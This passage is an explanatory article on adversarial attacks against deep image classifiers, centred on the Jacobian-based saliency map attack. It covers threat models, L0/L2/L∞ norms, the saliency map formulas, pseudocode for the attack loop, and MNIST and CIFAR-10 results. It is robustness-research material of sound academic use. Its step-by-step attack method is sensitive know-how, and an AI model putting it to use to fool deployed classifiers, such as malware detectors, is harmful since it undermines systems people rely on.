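# The Jacobian-based saliency map attack and other adversarial attacks on deep networks

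## Adversarial examples, threat models and perturbation norms

An adversarial attack alters the input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong answer. Image classifiers are the standard case. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a pig with a faint pattern added to it. A person still sees a pig, but the network labels the picture an airliner. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model misclassifies it but a person would not. The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation, written δ.

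Researchers have many methods for finding δ. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) selects a few input features, such as pixels, and changes them by a large amount. Most of the better-known alternatives change every pixel slightly. Comparing these attacks requires knowing what the attacker can see of the network and how to measure the size of a change, and both depend on what a classifier computes.

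### What an image classifier computes

A network receives a digital image as a list of numbers, called features. A grey-scale image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a widely used test set with ten classes, contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image has 3,072 features.

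The network passes this list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and constants, and afterwards they stay fixed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use a notation that keeps the last two stages apart. The final layer produces one raw score per class, the logits Z(x). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities F(x) that sum to 1:

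F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / (exp(Z(x)₁) + … + exp(Z(x)ₘ))

Suppose a network classifies images as cat, dog or ship, and a picture of a cat produces the logits 2, 1 and 0, respectively. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network predicts cat because it has the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted class also has the highest logit. An attacker who wants the network to predict dog therefore has to close the gap of 1 between the cat and dog logits.

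Training and attack both rely on gradients, but with respect to different things. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and training nudges the weights, over many pictures, in the direction that lowers it. An attacker leaves the weights alone. As Mądry and colleagues set it out, the attacker treats the weights θ as constants and optimises over the input x, whose correct label is y:

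- training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)
- attack: choose an allowed δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y)

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per feature. If the entry for some pixel is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, also computes this gradient. An attacker can instead differentiate every class output with respect to every feature. The resulting table of derivatives is the Jacobian, from which JSMA takes its name.

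### The discovery in deep networks

Research on inputs designed to fool a classifier is older than the boom in deep learning. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) cites work from 2004 onwards. The present literature began in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image flip the prediction of a deep network that otherwise performs very well. They found these changes with L-BFGS, a numerical optimiser.

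*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) lists several surprising findings about adversarial examples. Some altered images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye. The same altered image often fooled networks with different architectures or networks trained on different parts of the data, so the errors could not be explained by chance features of one training run. Much simpler models with no hidden layers were also vulnerable.

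Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still far easier to fool than human eyes after more than ten years of research. In one of their examples, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker may change each input feature by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range.

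### Threat models

That last figure depends on the 8/255 condition, and every result in this field depends on similar conditions, which are stated in a threat model. Carlini and colleagues say a threat model covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and they argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class. Sometimes only one direction of error matters, as when a malware author wants a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target. An image of a cat, for example, may need a smaller change to be classified as "dog" than as "ship". A success rate for targeted attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the targets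 were chosen. Carlini and Wagner report three figures for each attack, one for a randomly chosen wrong class, one for the easiest and one for the hardest.

Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture and the weights, so can compute any gradient. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines a black-box attacker as one who sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker as one with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights, or similar training data. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a no-box setting, in which the attacker has no direct access to the model. The term "black-box" is used loosely. It can mean that the attacker sees every class probability or only the predicted label,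 and the attacker may be allowed a hundred queries or a million.

White-box access may seem unrealistic, but researchers usually justify assuming it by citing Kerckhoffs' principle. This rule from cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues also argue that a network that withstands attackers with full knowledge will withstand attackers with less, while the reverse is not always true.

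The third part is the budget, the largest perturbation the attacker may use. Some limit is necessary because an attacker without one could replace the photograph of the pig with a photograph of an airliner, and the label "airliner" would then be correct. For images, the limit is usually a maximum distance between x and x + δ, plus the requirement that every feature stays a valid pixel value. Other fields need different limits. For example, an attacker may change malware by any amount, provided it still does its damage.

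### Smallest change or fixed budget

Once a distance is in place, there are two ways to pose the attacker's problem. One asks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here C is the predicted class, ‖δ‖ the size of the perturbation and n the number of features. For a targeted attack the condition becomes C(x + δ) = t, with t the chosen class. The alternative fixes a budget ε and asks for the most damage within it:

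maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

A smallest-change attack produces a distance for each image, and researchers then average these distances. A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image, which gives a success rate or a robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The distances contain more information, because anyone who knows the smallest successful δ for every image can compute the robust accuracy at any ε by counting the correctly classified images whose distance exceeds ε.

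Measurements at several budgets recover part of that information. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 91.67% accuracy on clean images. Its robust accuracy was 39.15% when each feature could move by 1/255, 6.46% at 2/255 and 0.04% at 4/255. So for roughly half of all test images, shifting each colour value by a single brightness level can break a correct prediction. Measuring only at the customary 8/255, where the network's accuracy is zero, would not reveal this.

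Neither problem has a practical exact solution for a deep network, so attacks search for adversarial examples and may miss them. A weak attack therefore makes the network look more robust than it is. It overestimates the smallest distance to an adversarial example, and it inflates robust accuracy because an image counts as robust whenever the search fails. Papers also differ on whether to count images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

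### L0, L2 and L∞

Almost all attacks measure δ with one of three norms. Carlini and Wagner define them as follows.

- L0 is the number of features that differ between the original and the altered input.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single feature.

Take an image with four features and the perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Two features change, so L0 is 2. L2 is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and L∞ is 0.4. (L0 is not a norm in the strict mathematical sense, since doubling every change leaves it the same, but the name has stuck.)

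The L0, L2 and L∞ norms can rank the same perturbations very differently. Changing all 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L0 of 3,072, an L2 of about 1.74 and an L∞ of 0.031. Changing a single feature from 0 to 1 gives a value of 1 under all three norms. The second perturbation is therefore smaller under L0 and L2 but about 32 times as large under L∞.

Papers use different conventions for perturbation size, so their numbers may not be directly comparable. Some authors write ε = 8 where others write 8/255 or 0.031. For colour images, L0 may count features or pixels. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour channels has changed, so a δ that changes all three channels of one pixel has an L0 of 1 in their paper and 3 in a paper that counts features.

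### How the norm shapes the attack

The choice of norm largely settles what the perturbation looks like. A linear score shows why. Let s be the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the right one, so that the prediction flips once s rises above zero, and suppose that s depends on three features through the gradient g = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1). A perturbation δ then raises the score by

g·δ = 0.5δ₁ − 0.3δ₂ + 0.1δ₃

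and the attacker wants this gain to be as large as the budget allows.

Under L∞ with ε = 0.1, each feature can change by up to 0.1 in either direction, regardless of how much the others change. The gain is therefore largest when every feature moves by the full 0.1 in the direction of its sign in g, which gives δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and a gain of 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.09. The third feature moves as far as the first, although its entry in g is only a fifth as large.

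Under L2 the features share one limit, because the squares of their changes may add up to no more than ε². For a given length of δ, g·δ is largest when δ points the same way as g, so the best perturbation is proportional to g. With ε = 0.1 it is about (0.085, −0.051, 0.017), and the gain is ε times the length of g, which is 0.1 × √0.35, or about 0.059. This is less than the 0.09 gained under L∞ because the L∞ perturbation is longer. Its Euclidean length is 0.173, and the best L2 perturbation of that length would gain about 0.102.

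If an L0 constraint lets the attacker change only one feature, the attacker picks the first, which has the largest derivative, and moves it as far as its range permits. If that feature starts at 0, it can go to 1, for a gain of 0.5.

An L0 attack makes sense only if x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1, a requirement that rarely matters much when ε is 0.03. L0 counts changes without regard to their size, so with no other limit the attacker could set the first feature to 10 or to 1,000 and gain 5 or 500. The budget would only rule out changing a second feature. The range limit can also affect which feature is best to change. If the first feature is already 0.9, it can rise by only 0.1, for a gain of 0.05. Lowering the second feature from 0.8 to 0 gains 0.24. The gain is the size of the derivative multiplied by the room to move, and *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in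 Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) includes the same per-feature limit in its formula for the best step.

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) treat these rules as interchangeable parts of an attack. Given any gradient, their L∞ step keeps only the signs of its entries, their L2 step divides the gradient by its length, and their L0 step keeps the sign of the largest entry and sets the rest to zero. Attackers can use other norms too. Duhme and colleagues varied p, the exponent in the general formula (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), between 1 and 2 across nine network architectures and four datasets. They found the best compromise between concentrated and smooth perturbations at values of p from 1.3 to 1.5, which are rarely used.

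With three features the gains are modest. But as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, the gain under L∞ is ε times the average size of the derivatives times the number of features, so at a fixed ε it grows with the size of the image. For 3,072 features with an average derivative of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the gain is about 0.96, nearly enough to close the gap between cat and dog in the earlier example. For the same gain, an L0 attacker needs to move about 96 features with average derivatives across their whole range, or fewer if some derivatives are well above average.

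Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this arithmetic explains adversarial examples in general, because deep networks behave almost linearly. The question is still unsettled, and Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric account in which the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat" extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of image space, so every image lies close to it.

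Deep networks are nonlinear, so a gradient is reliable only near the input where it is computed. A change of 0.03 per feature may be small enough for the gradient to remain accurate. Changing a pixel from black to white is a much larger step, and the initial derivative may predict its effect poorly. An attack that makes a few large changes therefore has good reason to recompute its derivatives as it goes.

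### Why a small norm is only a stand-in

A perturbation budget is meant to keep an image looking the same to a person, but norms measure this badly. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the simplest counterexample. Slightly rotating or shifting a photograph changes nearly every pixel value, so the norm is large, yet hardly anyone can tell. Conversely, a perturbation with a small norm can remove an edge that people rely on to recognise the object.

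Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested the assumption on people. Participants increased a perturbation of a photograph step by step until they could just see a difference, and 42 of them passed the attention checks. In one comparison, the perturbation changed 288 red values in a picture of a cat, all by the same amount. The median participant noticed the changes at 62 brightness levels when they were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. At each step, both versions alter the same number of values by the same amount, so their p-norms are equal for every p, and no choice of p can account for the result.

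People can often see perturbations within the standard budgets. Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people to say whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. They mostly missed changes of 1/255, but at 8/255 they were right more than 80% of the time. They had seen examples and knew what to look for, which presumably helped. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which uses the same 8/255 budget, describes its perturbations more carefully than most papers do, as small but "not strictly imperceptible". By one perceptual measure, they change a picture about as much as cropping two pixels off it and resizing it.

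Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are precise enough to test against and because a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A person must still be able to classify an adversarial example correctly, but may notice that something is off about it. The people who spotted the perturbed birds, for example, could presumably still see that they were birds. This distinction matters a great deal for attacks that change only a few pixels, because a handful of black pixels turned white is often easy to see.

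## How the Jacobian-based saliency map attack works

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) described the attack now known as JSMA. In each round, the attacker differentiates the network's outputs with respect to every input feature, uses the derivatives to score the features, and changes the highest-scoring ones by a fixed amount θ. The attack stops when the network predicts the target class or when the number of changed features reaches a limit, Υ.

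The test case was MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, light on a dark background. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the network takes 784 input features. It has ten output classes, one for each digit. The network was a version of LeNet, an early and fairly small design for reading digits.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Papernot and colleagues rank attackers by their knowledge. The strongest has the trained network, the training data and the training procedure, including the loss function. JSMA assumes the second-strongest attacker, who has only the trained network. Weaker attackers have only a substitute training set, the ability to query the network, or a record of some of its inputs and outputs.

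Papernot and colleagues describe the attacker's knowledge in JSMA as "network architecture", but they define that term to include the values of all weights and biases, so JSMA is a white-box attack.

The attack alters a particular input so that the network puts it in a class the attacker has chosen, for example so that it classifies an image of a 0 as a 7. Papernot and colleagues call this "source/target misclassification". They use "targeted misclassification" for the looser goal of producing any input, even meaningless speckles, that the network puts in the chosen class.

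"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" defines the attacker's problem as finding the smallest perturbation δ that succeeds. It leaves the norm open, but its experiments measure L0, as the percentage of pixels changed. The paper also requires the perturbation to be indistinguishable to humans, which is hard to reconcile with white dots on a black background. Its experiment with human participants tested whether people still read the digit correctly, which is a weaker requirement.

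The network must be feedforward, meaning that signals pass from input to output without loops, and its activation functions must be differentiable. Recurrent networks, which contain loops, would need a modified derivative.

### The forward derivative

Each round starts by computing the Jacobian, which Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative. Its entries are ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, where Fⱼ is the network's output for class j and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. For an MNIST image, the Jacobian has 10 × 784 = 7,840 entries. A loss gradient has only 784, because the loss combines the classes into one number. With the Jacobian, the attacker can see how a pixel affects the target class separately from how it affects the others.

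The chain rule gives these derivatives one layer at a time. A neuron with weights w and constant b receives the outputs h of the previous layer, forms z = w·h + b, and passes on f(z), where f is its activation function. Its derivative with respect to feature i is

∂f(z)/∂xᵢ = f′(z) × (w · ∂h/∂xᵢ)

In the first layer, h is the image, so ∂h/∂xᵢ is 1 for feature i and 0 for every other feature. The bracketed term is therefore the neuron's weight on feature i. The result for the first layer gives ∂h/∂xᵢ for the second, and so on up to the outputs. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate every term.

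Papernot and colleagues compute the Jacobian from input to output, which is why they call it the "forward derivative". Backpropagation computes the same matrix from output to input, one class at a time, so ten classes require ten passes. CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, uses backpropagation.

### A network with two inputs

Papernot and colleagues first illustrate the idea on a network small enough to plot. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output. They trained it to compute the logical AND of its inputs, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Fractional inputs count as the nearest whole number, so the correct answer for (0.7, 0.3) is 0.

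Every neuron uses the sigmoid function φ, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With the constants set to zero, the hidden neurons compute h₁ = φ(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂) and h₂ = φ(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂), and the output is F = φ(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂). Applying the chain rule twice gives

∂F/∂x₂ = φ′(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂) × (v₁ × φ′(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂) × w₁₂ + v₂ × φ′(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂) × w₂₂)

The slope φ′ equals φ(1 − φ). It peaks at 0.25 where the sigmoid's output is 0.5 and is close to zero where the output is near 0 or 1. The derivative of the whole network therefore spikes along the line where the output switches from 0 to 1 and is small elsewhere.

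An attacker looks for inputs near the spike. At (1, 0.37) the network's output is 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. At (1, 0.43) the output is 0.95, which rounds to 1, but the correct answer is still 0 because the input still rounds to (1, 0). Papernot and colleagues give the difference between the two inputs as 0.05, but it is 0.06. The output rises by 0.84 between them, an average slope of 14. Near (1, 0) the derivative is tiny, so a step of 0.06 from there would barely change the output.

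The same network also shows that a derivative can be a poor guide to the effect of a large step. At (1, 0) the derivative with respect to x₂ is close to zero, yet moving x₂ to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. (This isn't an adversarial example, because 1 AND 1 is 1.) JSMA usually takes steps this large on images.

### The saliency map

An image classifier has several outputs, so the attacker has to combine the derivatives for all classes into one score per feature. Papernot and colleagues call the list of scores an adversarial saliency map. For a target class t, let

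- αᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ, the effect of feature i on the target class
- βᵢ = the sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j ≠ t, its total effect on the other classes

The map for an attacker who increases features, which on MNIST means brightening pixels, is

S⁺(x, t)[i] = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0, and αᵢ × |βᵢ| otherwise

To make the network predict the target class, the attacker has to raise that class's output above all the others. Pixel i scores zero if brightening it lowers the target's output (αᵢ < 0) or raises the total output of the other classes (βᵢ > 0). Brightening any of the remaining pixels raises the target's output and lowers the others' total, so the attack ranks these pixels by the product αᵢ|βᵢ|.

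A second map serves an attacker who decreases features:

S⁻(x, t)[i] = 0 if αᵢ > 0 or βᵢ < 0, and |αᵢ| × βᵢ otherwise

Darkening a pixel has the opposite effect to brightening it, so an attacker who darkens pixels reverses both conditions. The attacker looks for pixels whose brightness lowers the target class's output and raises the outputs of the other classes.

The conditions are essential because the product −α × β can be the same for pixels that should be brightened and pixels that should not. It is 12 for a pixel with α = 3 and β = −4, which is an excellent choice to brighten, and also for one with α = −3 and β = 4. Brightening the second pixel would lower the target class's output and raise the combined output of the other classes. The conditions therefore exclude it from S⁺ but keep it in S⁻, since darkening it would have the opposite effect.

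Multiplying α by β is a debatable choice. Papernot and colleagues say a high score means that a feature raises the target, lowers the other classes significantly, or both, but one small factor can keep the score low even when the other is large. A pixel with α = 10 and β = −0.1 scores 1, while a pixel with α = 1.5 and β = −1.5 scores 2.25, although the first pixel widens the difference between the target and the sum of the others more than three times as fast.

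The map also doesn't account for how much each pixel's value can still change. One of the variants in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) corrects this by multiplying each derivative by that amount.

### Maps that explain and maps that attack

Saliency maps began as a way to explain a network's predictions. In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed taking the gradient of a single class score with respect to the pixels and displaying it as a picture. *Saliency Maps*, a documentation page for the Xplique library of explanation tools, gives the formula as |∇ₓf(x)| and quotes the original reasoning. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative changes the class score a lot, and such pixels can be expected to lie on the object in the image.

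That reasoning is close to a method of attack, but an explanatory map lacks some of the information an attacker needs. It takes absolute values, which discards the direction in which to change each pixel, and it describes only one class, which leaves out the effect on the others. An explanatory map is also computed once, usually for the class that the network predicts, while JSMA computes its map for a class that the image does not belong to and recomputes it after every change to the image.

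Papernot and colleagues nevertheless thought their maps showed something about what each class looks like. They ran the attack on a completely black image, once for each digit, and could clearly recognise the target in the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own stronger attacks, which find smaller perturbations, and recognised none of the digits. A network can evidently classify an image as a digit that a person wouldn't see in it, so the shapes JSMA produced are weak evidence about what the network requires.

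### Searching over pairs of pixels

In practice, very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues score pixels in pairs, adding the two pixels' derivatives before applying the conditions.

| | α (target class) | β (other classes) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel p | 5 | 0.1 | No, because β is positive |
| Pixel q | −0.5 | −6 | No, because α is negative |
| Both | 4.5 | −5.9 | Yes, with a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55 |

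Pixel p is excellent for the target and fails because of a tiny increase in the other classes. Pixel q strongly suppresses the other classes at a small cost to the target. Each makes up for the other's defect. In pseudocode, with J for the Jacobian and Γ for the set of pixels still available, the search is:

```
best_pair(J, Γ, t):
    best ← 0
    for each pair (p, q) of pixels in Γ:
        α ← J[t, p] + J[t, q]
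        β ← sum over all classes j ≠ t of (J[j, p] + J[j, q])
        if α > 0 and β < 0 and −α × β > best:
            best ← −α × β
            chosen ← (p, q)
    return chosen
```

An MNIST image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs of pixels, and the attack searches all the available pairs in every round. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so the attack takes much more computation on larger images. Searching groups of three would let pixels compensate for one another more often, but an MNIST image has about 80 million such groups.

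### The full loop

The complete attack on an MNIST image x repeats this search until it succeeds or runs out of budget:

```
x* ← x
Γ ← all 784 pixels
rounds ← 0
max_rounds ← 784 × Υ / 200, rounded down     (Υ in per cent)

while class(x*) ≠ t and rounds < max_rounds and Γ is not empty:
    J ← Jacobian of the network at x*
    (p, q) ← best_pair(J, Γ, t)
    add θ to x*[p] and x*[q], staying between 0 and 1
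    remove p from Γ if x*[p] is now 0 or 1
    remove q from Γ if x*[q] is now 0 or 1
    rounds ← rounds + 1

return x*
```

The 200 in the formula for the number of rounds is the product of 100, which converts the percentage Υ to a fraction, and 2, the number of pixels changed per round. Papernot and colleagues set Υ to 14.5% in their main experiments, which allows 56 rounds and therefore 112 changed pixels. They do not specify what happens if no pair meets the conditions. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, end their extended version of the attack in that case.

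Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1. Since every pixel lies between 0 and 1, this turns any chosen pixel white in one step. The pixel then leaves Γ, and the attack never considers it again. They describe the result as a best-first search without backtracking. Each round takes the pair that looks best at that moment, and no later round can undo the choice. A pixel chosen in an early round stays white and counts towards L0 even if it later turns out to be unnecessary. The final set of pixels may therefore be larger than it needs to be, even when the attack chose the best available pair every time.

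A smaller θ, such as 0.1, would let the attack return to a pixel and brighten it further, or leave it grey. The attack still could not darken the pixel again, because S⁺ only identifies pixels to brighten. Papernot and colleagues settled on +1 because smaller steps led the attack to change more pixels, and they wanted to keep that number low. An attacker who darkens pixels uses θ = −1 with S⁻, and the rest of the loop stays the same.

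Turning two pixels white can change the effect of all the others. The Jacobian computed in the next round reflects that change, but recomputing it does not undo a step whose effect the previous Jacobian predicted incorrectly.

Implementations do not always follow the published loop. CleverHans excludes pixels that are already white from the search, so it does not waste part of the budget on them. It also drops each pixel after one change, whatever the value of θ, so with θ = 0.1 no pixel changes by more than 0.1. In the darkening version, the published code mistakenly subtracts θ when θ is already negative, which makes the pixel brighter.

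### Logits or probabilities

The formulas above use F, which normally stands for the softmax probabilities, but Papernot and colleagues differentiated the ten logits in their implementation, so α and β are sums of ∂Z/∂x. They explain that softmax produces extreme derivatives because it forces the outputs to sum to 1, and that these derivatives make the saliency map less accurate. Carlini and Wagner call the logit version JSMA-Z and the softmax version JSMA-F. Papernot and colleagues told them that a later paper of theirs had used softmax.

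Both the softmax and logit versions of the attack come from Papernot and colleagues. Other writers have wrongly credited Carlini and Wagner, for the softmax version in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and for the logit version in Wiyatno and Xu's work.

The choice changes the algorithm more than it might seem. Softmax probabilities always sum to 1, so whatever some classes gain from a change in feature i, the others must lose:

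∂F₁/∂xᵢ + … + ∂Fₘ/∂xᵢ = 0, and therefore βᵢ = −αᵢ

The same holds for a pair of features, so β = −α. The conditions α > 0 and β < 0 are then equivalent, and the score −α × β becomes α². Since α is the sum of the two features' target derivatives, the best pair is the two features with the largest target derivatives. The attacker can pick the two largest of 784 derivatives instead of searching 306,936 pairs, and needs only the target class's row of the Jacobian.

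The argument for searching over pairs also fails with softmax, because every feature that raises the target probability meets the condition on β. Pixel p in the earlier example had α = 5 and β = 0.1, which is possible for logits, but with probabilities β would have to be −5. Wiyatno and Xu write the map with softmax probabilities but still explain the use of pairs by the strictness of the condition on β, an explanation that holds only for logits.

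With softmax, the forward derivative selects the same features as the gradient of the loss, although Papernot and colleagues present it as much more powerful than earlier methods based on that gradient. The standard loss for steering an image towards class t is −log Fₜ, and its derivative with respect to feature i is −αᵢ/Fₜ. Dividing by Fₜ rescales every feature's derivative equally, so the feature that lowers this loss fastest is the one with the largest αᵢ. JSMA-F then amounts to the L0 step that Sheatsley and colleagues describe, taken two features at a time and in one direction only.

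The identity also accounts for a result that Carlini and Wagner (2016) report without explanation in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. After they adapted JSMA to use a softmax output and replaced the product with the difference α − β, choosing one pixel at a time worked as well as choosing pairs. With β = −α, the difference is 2α, so the best pair is the two best single pixels.

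### What goes wrong with logits

Logits have no fixed sum, so a pixel can raise the target's logit and the others' together, and the condition on β excludes such pixels. But β counts every class equally, including classes that have no chance of being predicted. Carlini and Wagner point out that raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves the class's probability at practically zero, yet still counts as a change of 10 in β. They were surprised that the logit version works at all on ordinary networks.

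Combey and colleagues give an example in which the first class has a probability of 0.5, the target has 0.49, a third class has 0.01 and the rest have 0. The attacker only needs to overtake the first class. Suppose that there are four classes and that two pixels, A and B, have these logit derivatives:

| Class | Probability | ∂Z/∂x for pixel A | ∂Z/∂x for pixel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (predicted) | 0.50 | −1 | 3 |
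| 2 (target) | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 5 | −5 |

Brightening pixel A raises the target and lowers its only rival, but a single-pixel map based on logits rejects it because β is −1 + 0 + 5 = 4. For pixel B, β is 3 + 0 − 5 = −2, which gives it a score of 2, although brightening it raises the rival three times as fast as the target. In both cases, the fourth class determines the sign of β even though its probability is zero.

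The softmax derivative avoids this mistake. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ = Fₜ × (∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − (F₁ × ∂Z₁/∂xᵢ + … + Fₘ × ∂Zₘ/∂xᵢ))

Here each class counts in proportion to its probability, and the fourth class drops out. The target's probability changes at a rate of 0.49 × (1 + 0.01), or about 0.49, for pixel A, and 0.49 × (1 − 1.99), or about −0.49, for pixel B. So the logit map selects pixel B, which makes the target less likely, and discards pixel A, which makes it more likely. Combey and colleagues point out more generally that JSMA's conditions on the logits do not guarantee that the target's probability will rise. When the network assigns nearly all the probability to the predicted class, that class gets almost all the weight in the formula, and the softmax derivative essentially measures how fast the target's logit rises relative to the predicted class's logit.

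The factor Fₜ at the front is one source of the extreme values that worried Papernot and colleagues. If the target starts with a probability of one in a million, all its derivatives are tiny. But they all shrink by the same factor, so their order doesn't change and the attack picks the same pixels. This becomes a problem when the numbers are so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, has this effect. It divides the logits by a constant T, often 100, during training and drops the division afterwards, so the logits become about T times larger than usual. The softmax probabilities are then almost exactly 0 or 1, and most of their derivatives round to zero. Against distilled networks, Wiyatno and Xu's softmax version succeeded on 0.1% of MNIST images and their logit version on all images. Carlini and Wagner had found that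 both versions fail, the logit version because larger logits also magnify the influence of classes with negligible probability. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of targets, since Wiyatno and Xu count only the easiest of the nine wrong classes for each image.

Tests on undefended networks also do not show which version is better. The average number of changes for the easiest target class was as follows.

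| | MNIST, softmax | MNIST, logits | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 17 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Wiyatno and Xu | 17.9 | 52.0 | 15.5 | 42.2 |

On MNIST, the two papers report similar results for softmax, and in both it needs fewer changes than logits, though by very different margins. On CIFAR-10, their results conflict on which version is better. Carlini and Wagner's gap on CIFAR-10 is even wider for a randomly chosen target, with 110 changes for softmax and 58 for logits. A figure for "JSMA" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which outputs the attack differentiated.

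## Test results, cost and faster versions of the saliency map attack

Papernot and colleagues first ran JSMA on ten MNIST images, one of each digit, with no limit on the number of changed pixels. They tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine other digits, and all 90 attempts succeeded. For the main experiment they did the same with 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets, for a total of 270,000 attempts. With θ = +1 and a limit of 14.5% of the pixels, 97.10% of the attempts succeeded. The successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second. Raising the limit further barely helped. The success rates for the three sets were within 0.2 percentage points of one another, so it made little difference whether an image was in the training set.

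The 97% success rate is for one network. Combey and colleagues trained two networks of the same LeNet-5 design. JSMA succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on the one with 98.94% test accuracy, but in 87.34% on the one with 99.49%. Two networks are too few to show that accuracy caused the gap, but the success rate can evidently differ by about nine percentage points between networks with the same design and similar accuracy.

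Darkening pixels (θ = −1) worked less well. Papernot and colleagues succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, changing 3.62% of pixels. They suggest that removing pixels leaves the network with less information to classify. A simpler explanation may be that most of an MNIST image is already black, so the attack can only erase parts of the digit. Darkening does worse mainly on difficult targets. When Wiyatno and Xu set no limit and counted only the easiest target for each image, darkening succeeded on every MNIST image and needed 16.9 changes, about as many as the 17.9 for brightening.

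### Easy and hard digits

Success also depended on the original and target digits. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were the hardest to turn into another digit, and images of 1, 7 and 9 were the easiest. It was very hard to turn images into a 1 or 7, and easy to turn them into a 0, 8 or 9.

Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attack. The harder pairs needed more changes to leave the original class, but then about the same number to reach the target. They connect this with the network's greater confidence in some digits. Confidence in the original digit may explain why a 0 is harder to change than a 1, but it doesn't explain why 1 and 7 are difficult targets. A more likely cause there is that the attack only adds white pixels, and a 1 or a 7 contains few of them. Carlini and Wagner's finding that their own MNIST network classified a completely black image as a 1 and a completely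 white one as an 8 fits this explanation.

To compare pairs of digits more carefully, Papernot and colleagues ran the attack with nine different limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and defined the hardness of turning source digit s into target t as

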